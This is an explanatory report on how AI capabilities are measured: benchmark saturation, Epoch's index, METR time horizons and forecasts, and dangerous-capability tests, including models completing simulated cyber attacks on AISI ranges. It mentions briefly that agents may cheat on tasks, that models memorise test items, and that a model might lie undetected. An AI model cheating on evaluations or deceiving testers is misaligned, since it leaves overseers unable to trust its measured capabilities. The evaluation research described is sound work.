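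The general pattern fits MMLU and FrontierMath, but Esposito and Zhang assume the shape of φ rather than measure it. Their own data are pay rates from micro1, a company that supplies experts for AI training and evaluation. The data show that harder evaluation work pays better, which makes the rising cost plausible. They don't show how fast benchmarks lose their value, which Esposito and Zhang list as an unanswered question.

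A question can look hard simply because it is broken, so SWE-bench Verified also gives a reason to doubt that the useful information is in the hardest questions. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that were hard for its model and found that most were faulty. GPT-5.2 also apparently solved some nearly impossible tasks from memory, although Esposito and Zhang expect contamination to affect hard questions less.

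The legal part of the argument is weaker. The main AI laws identify the models they cover mostly by training computation, and none of those described earlier lets a developer comply by reaching a benchmark score. Weak tests matter more inside companies. OpenAI, for example, says its evaluations inform its decisions about safety and release. Saturation affects some rules less than others. If a rule applies to any system that can do a certain task, a test that every leading system passes still correctly identifies the systems the rule covers, provided the test is valid and the models weren't trained on it. The test doesn't work if the rule depends on which system is strongest, or on how far a system is above the threshold.

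Esposito and Zhang propose keeping the questions secret while publishing who writes them, how they are checked for contamination and when they are retired. NIST has adopted part of this idea in a programme, announced in July 2026, that tests models on data their developers cannot see (PYMNTS, *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*).

### Combining benchmarks into one index

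Because tests wear out, a model from 2023 and one from 2026 may have few useful benchmarks in common. Item-response theory, which exam boards developed to compare students who sat different papers, offers a way to link them. Epoch AI uses it for the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the slope, which sets how sharply scores rise as ability increases. When ability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. Two benchmarks in the index, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same difficulty, 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model with an ability of 150 should score about 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI separates models well when their ability is close to its difficulty, but it is less useful for models far above or below that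 level.

Nobody knows the abilities or the difficulties in advance, so the program estimates them together. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 0.1. Model A scores 50% on the easier one and model B scores 73%, which puts B 10 points above A. On the harder benchmark, B scores 27% and model C scores 50%, which puts C 10 points above B. C must then be 20 points above A, although the two were never tested on the same benchmark. The real calculation finds the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the scores at once. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) stresses that this calculation uses no information about release dates or computing power.

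The index can rank models by overall benchmark performance, with a margin of error. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with an interval from about 151.5 to 158.4. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had set a record of 161, one point ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro. The two models were effectively tied if their intervals were even roughly as wide as Gemini 3 Pro's.

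An ECI score is meaningful only in comparison with other scores, because Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. No score marks where a system becomes dangerous. Epoch AI warns in its *FAQ* that a specialised model can score low while being very capable in its own field. Epoch AI's separate cyber index would be more relevant to the hospital attack in the earlier example. The ECI is also a poor guide to whether AI has reached human level. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* points out that some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for models, so one scale of difficulty can't fit both people and models.

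### Why "slowing" and "accelerating" depend on the scale

Statements about the speed of progress need a scale with equal steps, like degrees Celsius, so they run into Lewis's objection that AI capability has no natural unit. Suppose the best score on a benchmark rises like this over four years:

| Year | Score | Gain in percentage points | Position on an ECI-type scale (slope 1) | Odds of success |
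|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | – | 0 | 1 to 1 |
| 2 | 73% | 23 | 1 | 2.7 to 1 |
| 3 | 88% | 15 | 2 | 7.3 to 1 |
| 4 | 95% | 7 | 3 | 19 to 1 |

The three columns describe the same results, but progress is slowing when measured in percentage points, steady on the ECI-type scale and accelerating in odds. The results do not show which of these measures tracks capability.

Epoch AI says that its scale is linear, so a 10-point gain should in theory be equally "impressive" anywhere on it. It also says that a change in the slope of the trend means faster or slower progress. Lewis replies that the equal steps come from the formula. Epoch AI assumes that every benchmark has the same S-shaped curve, differing only in position and steepness. A different curve would space the models differently, and the *Rosetta Stone* paper found that a clipped straight line fitted the scores about as well. Without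 some such assumption, the data only show how the models rank. Even if the steps were equal, they would measure how well models answer benchmark questions, which may not rise in proportion to how well they do what people want them to do.

Epoch AI found that the best ECI score began rising 90% faster in April 2024, and notes that METR's measure of task length also sped up that year. Lewis offers another explanation, which is that new tests may have tilted the index towards the strengths of new models. Developers were then introducing "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and researchers were releasing many tests that suited them, in mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning. Benchmarks from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average as earlier ones, and WeirdML shows no acceleration on its own. METR combined easier and harder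 sets of tasks, so its measure could have a similar flaw.

Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive, because steeper slopes would also appear if the index were correctly allowing for sharper tests. The acceleration may well be real, but two measures that could share a flaw support it less strongly than two independent ones would.

Claims that progress is slowing can also rest on a flawed benchmark. The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before OpenAI audited the benchmark, but the audit found that about 82 tasks, 16% of the total, were faulty, which left little room for improvement. OpenAI reported a rise from 23.3% to 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro in eight months, so people on either side of the debate over regulation could choose the benchmark that supports their case.

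Lewis's objection does not apply to some statements about speed. If one company's model reaches a certain score nine months after another's, stretching the scale doesn't change that gap. Lewis recommends replacing general questions with specific ones, such as how many security incidents involve AI or what insurers charge to cover them. These measures are imperfect too, but a legislator can tell what a doubling in security incidents would mean.

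### What to ask when someone cites a score

1. Which model and scaffold produced the score, when, and who ran the test?
2. How many tasks were there, and is the difference larger than the margin of error?
3. Is the figure an average, the best of several attempts, or the share of tasks solved every time?
4. What counted as a success, and have people who do this work checked the answers marked correct?
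5. Could the model have seen the tasks or their solutions, in training or during the test?
6. What is the highest score an honest system could get, and how close are the leading systems to it?
7. If the claim compares AI with people, who were they, and did they have the same time, tools and chances to revise?
8. What do the same systems score on other tests of the same ability?
9. If the claim is about speed, does it still hold on another scale, or in months, money or incidents?

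## Measuring task length and projecting the trend

A benchmark percentage has no unit that is meaningful outside the test. METR tries to address this by measuring tasks in human working time. An agent's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person needs. An agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

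Legislators can picture two hours of work more easily than a score of 154 on an index, and METR's chart of time horizons is now among the best-known evidence in the debate over AI rules. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, credit the chart with helping to start the campaign for slower AI development, whose supporters include Senator Sanders and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

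### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR starts with a collection of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They range from looking up a fact to completing jobs that take a person about 30 hours. Each task is self-contained and has clear instructions, and a program can score the result.

METR then pays professionals to do the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. They average about five years of relevant experience, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Typically about four people attempted each task. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which gives a single slow attempt less influence than an ordinary average would. For example, successes of one hour and four hours give √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, while the ordinary average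 would be 2.5. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR had no usable measurement for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate.

To test an AI model, METR chooses a scaffold for it using a small practice set of tasks, then has the resulting agent attempt every task in the main set six times. Staff check whether the agent cheated in any run and whether it had enough processing to finish.

The last step is to fit a curve to each agent's results. If p is the chance that the agent succeeds at a task that takes a person t minutes, the curve is

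log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β·log₂(t).

The left side is the natural logarithm of the odds of success. On the right, log₂(t) is the number of times a one-minute task has to double in length to reach t minutes, so it is 1 for two minutes and 10 for 1,024 minutes. α is the agent's log-odds of success on a one-minute task, and β is the amount the log-odds fall each time the task length doubles. At a 50% chance of success, the odds are 1 to 1 and their logarithm is 0, so the 50% horizon is the value of t at which log₂(t) = α/β.

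Take an agent with α = 6 and β = 0.6. Then log₂(t) = 6/0.6 = 10, and its 50% horizon is 2¹⁰ = 1,024 minutes, or about 17 hours. For the 80% horizon, the odds are 4 to 1 and their logarithm is about 1.39. This gives log₂(t) = (6 − 1.39)/0.6 ≈ 7.7, which is about 206 minutes, or 3.4 hours. The same curve gives the agent's chance of success at any other length:

| Time the task takes a person | Agent's chance of success |
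|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 97% |
| 1 hour | 92% |
| 3.4 hours | 80% |
| 8 hours | 66% |
| 17 hours | 50% |
| 40 hours | 32% |

A witness who cites a horizon should therefore state the success rate as well. METR's first figures for GPT-5, which tdo (2025) posted in *tdko's Shortform*, were two hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, a similar gap. A hospital that wanted 99% reliability would have to look at much shorter tasks. The formula gives a 99% horizon of about five minutes for the agent in the example, but METR does not publish horizons at that level because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them accurately.

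Even the 80% figure is partly a by-product of the formula. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't fit the easy tasks and the hard tasks separately. METR pointed out in a January 2026 note that an agent's 80% horizon can fall when it gets better at very long tasks, because the new successes flatten the whole curve.

### What a horizon does not mean

The horizon measures difficulty, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent works for two hours. Agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. A thousand one-hour problems also don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them at the same time. METR wants tasks that are harder to split up, such as repairing a complicated system in which each fix reveals a new fault.

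A 50% success rate can also combine tasks a model always completes with tasks it always fails. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest. Across 26 models, Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60% expected if each run were independent. Trying again therefore helps less than the earlier calculation for independent attempts suggests. An attacker whose agent fails to get into a network will often do better to try a different network.

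The people METR times are also new to the job. METR compares them to new hires or freelance contractors, who lack the background knowledge of someone who has worked on a project for years. An agent with an eight-hour horizon might match a day's work by a new contractor, but the hospital's own payroll engineer could do the same work much faster.

### The measurements so far

When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, the best models' horizons had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest.

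The doubling time since 2019 was 196 days on both the old and new tasks. For models released since 2023, it fell from 165 days on the old tasks to 131 on the new ones, and for models released since 2024, it fell from 109 to 89. Some of that change came from the tasks, since the estimates also changed for the same models. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214, and the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. Anyone who quotes a doubling time should say which tasks and starting year it is based on.

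The table gives 50% horizons on the newer tasks. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
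| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide because METR was running out of tasks that were too hard for it. To find where an agent's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs plenty of tasks that the agent usually fails, but Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. This is the saturation problem again, and it also makes the estimates depend more on the method of analysis. In March 2026, METR reported that correcting one modelling mistake had cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on older models.

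In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. A month later, it ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to the model's abilities. METR's evaluation of Claude Mythos 5 (2026) concluded that the model was roughly on trend, but probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. The model sometimes misread subtle instructions, and on an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success.

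Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on 20 November 2026. They added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. METR was able to test longer tasks partly by estimating most of the human times in the new set instead of measuring them.

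Some of the new tasks also call for judgment. In one, models designed AI evaluations for METR's own research, and METR's staff scored the designs. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, as Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Press reports also say that the staff found none of the designs useful, which sounds harsher than METR's own wording. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

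Models are also improving at tasks that require judgment, but METR has too few of these tasks to measure how fast. A legislator can use the 3.6-month doubling time to project progress on well-specified technical work that a computer can check, but has no comparable figure for choosing a research direction or deciding whether a policy is wise.

### Are the human times right?

Every horizon depends on how long people take to complete the tasks, and METR treats those times as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results while allowing for errors in those times, which made the confidence intervals 14% wider. METR also ignores people who tried a task and failed, although many of them would presumably have needed longer than those who succeeded. Accounting for these failures made the horizons 28% to 47% longer.

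People also differ greatly in speed. If METR's experts were all unusually fast or slow, by as much as one person typically differs from another, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. A true horizon of 40 hours could be measured as anything from 17 to 92. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because multiplying all the horizons by the same number does not affect the growth rate. If horizons of one and two hours were measured as 2.3 and 4.6, the second would still be double the first.

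The doubling time would be wrong if the error grew or shrank with the length of the task. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR introduced such a bias by giving harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, the times recorded for long tasks would be shorter than an average expert would need, and horizons would be growing faster than METR's chart indicates.

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* makes another argument that METR's figures are too low. People also fail at long tasks, so holding an agent to a fixed 50% standard may be unfair. The paper instead looks for the longest tasks at which an agent is more reliable than the people METR hired. By that measure, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, against 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. The measure is closer to what an employer would want to know, but it depends on where the sloping reliability curves for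 agents and people cross, and a small error in either curve can move that point a long way.

### Does ten times longer mean ten times harder?

Lewis's objection that capability has no natural unit also applies to task length. Minutes measure time uniformly, but doubling a task's length does not always increase its difficulty by the same amount.

METR assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated the relationship from METR's data instead, and found that difficulty hardly changes for tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes. A model that can do three-minute tasks can do most 30-minute tasks, so progress from three minutes to 30 is much easier than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases on METR's chart.

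The estimates changed most for older models from the GPT-4 era, with horizons between two and 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates fell outside METR's 95% intervals. The methods nearly agreed for the strongest models. Nguyen and Fithian do not challenge the exponential growth that METR finds when it plots horizons against release dates, which are not used to calculate the horizons. They also calculated a general ability score for each model, which matched METR's horizons almost exactly after suitable rescaling. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of ability at software tasks even where its labels in minutes and hours are misleading.

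Future measurements could be a bigger problem. The relationship between human time and difficulty is close to a straight line for most tasks up to about 30 hours, but it may not stay straight for tasks that take a month. If it flattened again, the horizon could jump from one month to six with little improvement in the model.

### Are the tasks realistic?

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* (Witkin, 2026) objects that people treat the chart as a sign that AI will soon replace many knowledge workers, even though it is based on unrealistic software tasks. METR accepts much of this criticism and describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than most paid work, which involves other people and goals that no program can score. It also found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests.

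Human time may also be a poor guide to difficulty outside software. METR found only a weak link between the two for tasks that involve understanding videos. Nguyen and Fithian cite a similar result from Mertens and colleagues for a broad range of economically relevant tasks. METR did find that horizons grew exponentially in several other fields, but it expects them to differ by several orders of magnitude across different kinds of valuable work. An AI system with a 40-hour horizon on METR's tasks could have a horizon of minutes in some other job.

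In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) estimates the gap using data that OpenAI and Google have published about their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the horizons Naam estimates on METR's scale are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal puts the internal horizons at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google. The comparison is rough because Naam converted scores on Epoch AI's index into horizons instead of using METR measurements of the same models. Some of the employees' tasks may also have been impossible. Still, a 2.3-fold error in the human times would explain only a small part of the gap.

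The chart can still be useful to a regulator. In the hospital example, a criminal's agent has a clear goal and can tell when it has reached the patient records, so METR's clean tasks resemble the attack more than they resemble nursing or management. But the tasks don't include defenders who notice the attack and respond.

### From a trend to a forecast

If horizons keep doubling at a constant rate, drafters can estimate how long they will be when a law takes effect. The formula is

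H(t) = H₀ · 2^(t/D),

where H₀ is the horizon today, t is the number of months from now and D is the doubling time in months. A bill introduced in December 2026 that takes 18 months to bind would apply from June 2028. At a 3.6-month doubling time, 18 months is five doublings, and horizons would be 2⁵ = 32 times as long. At seven months, it is about 2.6 doublings, and horizons would be about six times as long. Starting from a 40-hour working week, the law would meet models with horizons of about 32 working weeks in one case and six in the other.

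The choice of doubling time matters more the longer the wait:

| Months until the law binds | Growth at a 3.6-month doubling | Growth at a 7-month doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 12 | 10 times | 3.3 times |
| 18 | 32 times | 5.9 times |
| 36 | 1,024 times | 35 times |

An error in the estimate of today's horizon has a fairly small effect on the projected dates. If the true horizon were 2.3 times shorter, models would reach any given horizon only about four months later at the fast rate, or eight months later at the slow one. METR finds that the 80% horizon grows at about the same rate as the 50% horizon, so if the 80% horizon is one-fifth as long, it will reach today's 50% level in about eight months at the fast rate and 16 at the slow one.

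Drafters can also estimate when models will reach a given horizon by rearranging the formula as t = D · log₂(H/H₀). According to *The "Length" of "Horizons"*, METR has suggested that substantially automating AI research might require a horizon of tens of hours, and catastrophic harm a horizon of one month. A month is about 167 working hours. Starting from 40 hours, models would reach that in seven months at the fast rate and 14 at the slow one. But these levels are guesses, and no experiment links a one-month horizon to catastrophe. The essay is sceptical of the whole idea of time horizons, and questions whether anyone could sensibly describe Isaac Newton's productivity as the length of one.

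METR fits an exponential curve because it matched the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that shoots up to infinity. It rejects an S-shaped curve, which would level off, because it sees no sign of a slowdown. Tiny differences in the data would also give very different ceilings when only the early part of an S-curve is available. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four reasonable curves to the later Time Horizon 1.1 results. All four fitted about equally well but gave very different forecasts, so a close fit to past horizons is weak evidence for any particular forecast.

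### What could bend the curve

Growth could slow because one source of it runs out. Much of the recent progress comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, predicted that horizons would return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of computing spending. A company can multiply a small part of its budget by ten in a year, but it can't do that for long once that part is most of the budget. The 3.6-month doubling that METR found in November amounts to tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown had not appeared by then.

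Reinforcement learning also works best when a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and warned that progress in other areas might not have sped up as much. METR's horizons could therefore keep doubling while abilities that depend on judgment improve more slowly.

Growth could also speed up if AI makes AI research faster. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* because METR estimated in November that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, mostly due to AI. They now expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. The public can't fully check METR's estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that *Independent Assessment of AI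 R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) found most informative. A small pilot offers further support. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) found that people using Claude Fable 5 worked 1.8 times as fast as people using Opus 4.6.

The models behind the 3.6-month figure already benefited from whatever help AI gave their developers, so simply adding this speed-up to the measured trend would be a mistake. The curve steepens only if that help keeps growing. If the pace of progress doubled again and D fell to 1.8 months, horizons would grow 1,024-fold in 18 months instead of 32-fold.

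### How earlier projections turned out

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who later joined METR, published predictions for the year. The longest measured horizon was then about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Extending the trend since 2019 gave a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra suspected that progress had sped up and gave a median prediction of 24 hours, with a 60% chance of between 15 and 40 hours.

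Within weeks, METR estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. Cotra wrote on 5 March that her forecast already felt much too conservative. She did not take the estimate literally because its uncertainty interval was huge. But she no longer found it very plausible that agents would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress. By November the best models could do tasks that take about a working week, at the top of her original range. Her median was too low by a factor of about 1.7, which is less than three months of progress at the recent rate.

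METR's doubling times from January provide another test. Starting from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes, the 196-day doubling time since 2019 would give a horizon of about 19 hours after a year. The 131-day doubling time since 2023 would give 37 hours, and the 89-day doubling time since 2024 would give 92 hours. The 37-hour projection came closest to the roughly 40 hours METR found in November. However, this test covers only one year, and METR changed its tasks before the year ended.

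Forecasters have also expected too much. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalls having seen a reasonably compelling case that horizons might reach eight hours by August 2025 because companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning. GPT-5, the best model METR had measured by then, reached two hours 17 minutes. Progress had sped up somewhat, but without the large jump Greenblatt had thought possible. Six months later, Opus 4.6 passed eight hours.

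## Testing for dangerous capabilities and interpreting a negative result

A time horizon summarises how well a model does on many kinds of technical work, so it can't show whether the model would help someone make a biological weapon or break into a hospital's network. To study dangers like these, evaluators start from a specific harm and work backwards to the steps that lead to it. They test whether the model can carry out those steps, or help a person carry them out, and compare the results with what people manage without the model.

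### From a feared harm to a test

Testing starts with a threat model, a description of who might cause the harm, with what resources and by what route. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 uses two threat models for chemical and biological weapons. In CB-1, people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, get significant help making and using a known weapon. In CB-2, a well-resourced team uses the model in place of one of the few world-leading specialists it would otherwise need to develop a new weapon. A test for CB-1 has to show whether beginners do better with the model, and a test for CB-2 has to compare the model's judgment with that of top experts.

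Evaluators then divide the route into steps. Someone trying to make a biological weapon would have to plan the project, obtain materials, do the laboratory work and use the weapon. Evaluators divide the attack on the hospital network in the same way. If most people can already manage a step with a search engine, a model that explains it adds no marginal risk. The most informative tests therefore cover the steps where people usually fail.

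Nobody can safely test the whole route to a biological weapon, so biologists use harmless stand-ins for parts of it. Cyber evaluators can build an imitation company network, called a cyber range, and let the model attack it from beginning to end. This is largely why evidence about cyber attacks is now much clearer than evidence about biology.

### Four kinds of test

Question sets are the cheapest method. The Virology Capabilities Test asks about practical problems in virology, some involving images. Anthropic reports that experts scored 22% on average and Mythos 5.1 scored 58%. The model's score shows knowledge, but a person who can answer a question about an experiment may still be unable to do it.

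Agent tasks require a longer piece of work. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 out of 1 on two long virology planning tasks, just above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. A computer can mark such tasks quickly, but the marks may not reflect whether a plan would work. Anthropic intends to retire another of its automated biology tests because it increasingly doubts that the results meaningfully predict biological success.

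In expert probing, often called red teaming, specialists work with a model for hours or days and judge how useful it is. Anthropic's experts rated Mythos 5.1 from 0 (no more useful than textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning it saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemists thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. With so few raters, one person's opinion can change the overall result.

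An uplift trial compares people who have the model with people who don't. Some trials take place entirely at a computer. For *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), researchers recruited 57 beginners to answer biology questions or do programming tasks. Trials in a real laboratory cost far more, but they come closest to measuring the harm that worries legislators.

| Method | Cost and speed | What a good result for the model shows | What a poor result shows |
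|---|---|---|---|
| Question sets | Cheap; hours | It has relevant knowledge | It probably lacks knowledge needed for the harm, if the questions are valid |
| Agent tasks and cyber ranges | Moderate; costly to build, then hours or days to run | It can do the work in the test's conditions | It failed with this scaffold and this much computation |
| Expert probing | Expensive; days or weeks | Specialists find it useful | These specialists couldn't get much from it |
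| Randomised uplift trials | Very expensive; months | It makes people like the participants more successful | Any benefit to people like these was too small for the trial to detect |

### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind, which took place in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters off. Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group each sample came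 from.

The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). AI users had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also got further through the work and was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

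This is fairly good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn beginners into competent laboratory workers, but weaker evidence that they gave no help. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the tasks proved much harder than expected. They calculate that, with so few successes in either group, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

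The participants may also have used the models badly. They had four hours of training in AI use, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work. But people who used the models more were no more successful, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. The models often suggested wrong materials for one of the tasks, and a beginner may not recognise mistakes that an expert would catch. Over the eight weeks, participants with access to AI came to see it as less useful, while those without access came to see it as more useful.

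The trial took about 22,600 hours of participants' time, and its results appeared in February 2026, six months after it ended. The models it tested are now more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against using the results as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do.

### The UK's hardest cyber range

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has had to keep replacing its cyber tests with harder ones. It began in 2023 by questioning chat models, then added "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model must exploit a weakness in a computer system to find a hidden string of text. No model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of them, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

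These challenges test one skill at a time, so AISI also built ranges that require a whole attack. The Last Ones, a small and weakly defended company network, takes 32 steps to compromise, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security, and AISI did not deliberately plant a way in. AISI published the results on 1 December 2026 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) gives the number of runs.

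| Range | Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 (an infrastructure fault stopped a twelfth run) |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 attempts are unlikely to be luck. If its true success rate on this range were below 78%, it would solve all 12 less than 5% of the time (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). Its quickest run took five hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). That cost is well below the $1,000 that the criminal in the hospital example could spend on each attempt.

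The result still falls short of supporting the hospital claim. AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards off, so a member of the public using the ordinary product would not get the same help. Thesis9 adds that no security team was watching the network and that a set-up error gave the model a head start. The NCSC nevertheless responded to the result by saying that organisations must reassess their resilience now, as Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*.

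### Do tests of separate steps exaggerate the danger?

Sceptics argue that a model can pass a test of every step towards a harm and still be unable to cause it. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and an agent succeeds at each of them 95% of the time. If one failure ends the attack, the agent will complete it only about 19% of the time (0.95³² ≈ 0.19). At 90% per step, it will succeed about 3% of the time.

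Real results follow this pattern to some extent. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports the model's results on three sets of challenges. The model solved 20 of 22 separate tasks at least once, but its average success rate on full attack scenarios was 59%. On the third set, which requires finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware, it succeeded at 39% of the hard challenges and none of the "Elite" ones. The biology trial also fits the pattern, since models that outscored experts on written virology questions gave beginners little measurable help with laboratory work.

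Evaluators reply that the multiplication assumes an attacker gets only one try at each step. If the agent can try every step twice and the attempts are independent, its chance of completing the attack rises from 19% to 92%. Attempts by the same model are usually not fully independent, but an agent can also look for another route. The better answer is to test whole attacks, as AISI now does. On Zero Energy, the strongest models succeeded every time.

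Separate tests are also useful for screening. A model that can't do an essential step, even with a good scaffold and plenty of computation, is unlikely to complete the attack alone. If a model passes, it needs a more realistic test before anyone concludes that it is dangerous. Anthropic (2026) takes roughly this view of its own quick biology tests. Its models now pass most of them, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but it says the passes aren't enough to show that the risk is high.

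The sceptics' objection is therefore much stronger for biology than for hacking. Even the laboratory trial did not require participants to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project, which probably made the work easier than a real attempt. In cyber security, the remaining gap is between undefended ranges and networks with people guarding them. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted listed better ways of connecting AI capabilities to actual security outcomes among the field's priorities.

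### Why a failure is weaker evidence than a success

A model that breaks into a test network without help has shown that it can, but a failure shows only that it didn't succeed under the conditions the evaluators set. CFG's *AI governance challenges part 1* gives the example of testing whether a model can lie. One clear lie in a hundred tests is strong evidence that it can, while a hundred honest answers show only that it didn't lie in those situations. Even if those situations were a random sample of ordinary use, the model could still lie about 3% of the time, because a model with that rate has about a 5% chance of giving a hundred honest answers in a row (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

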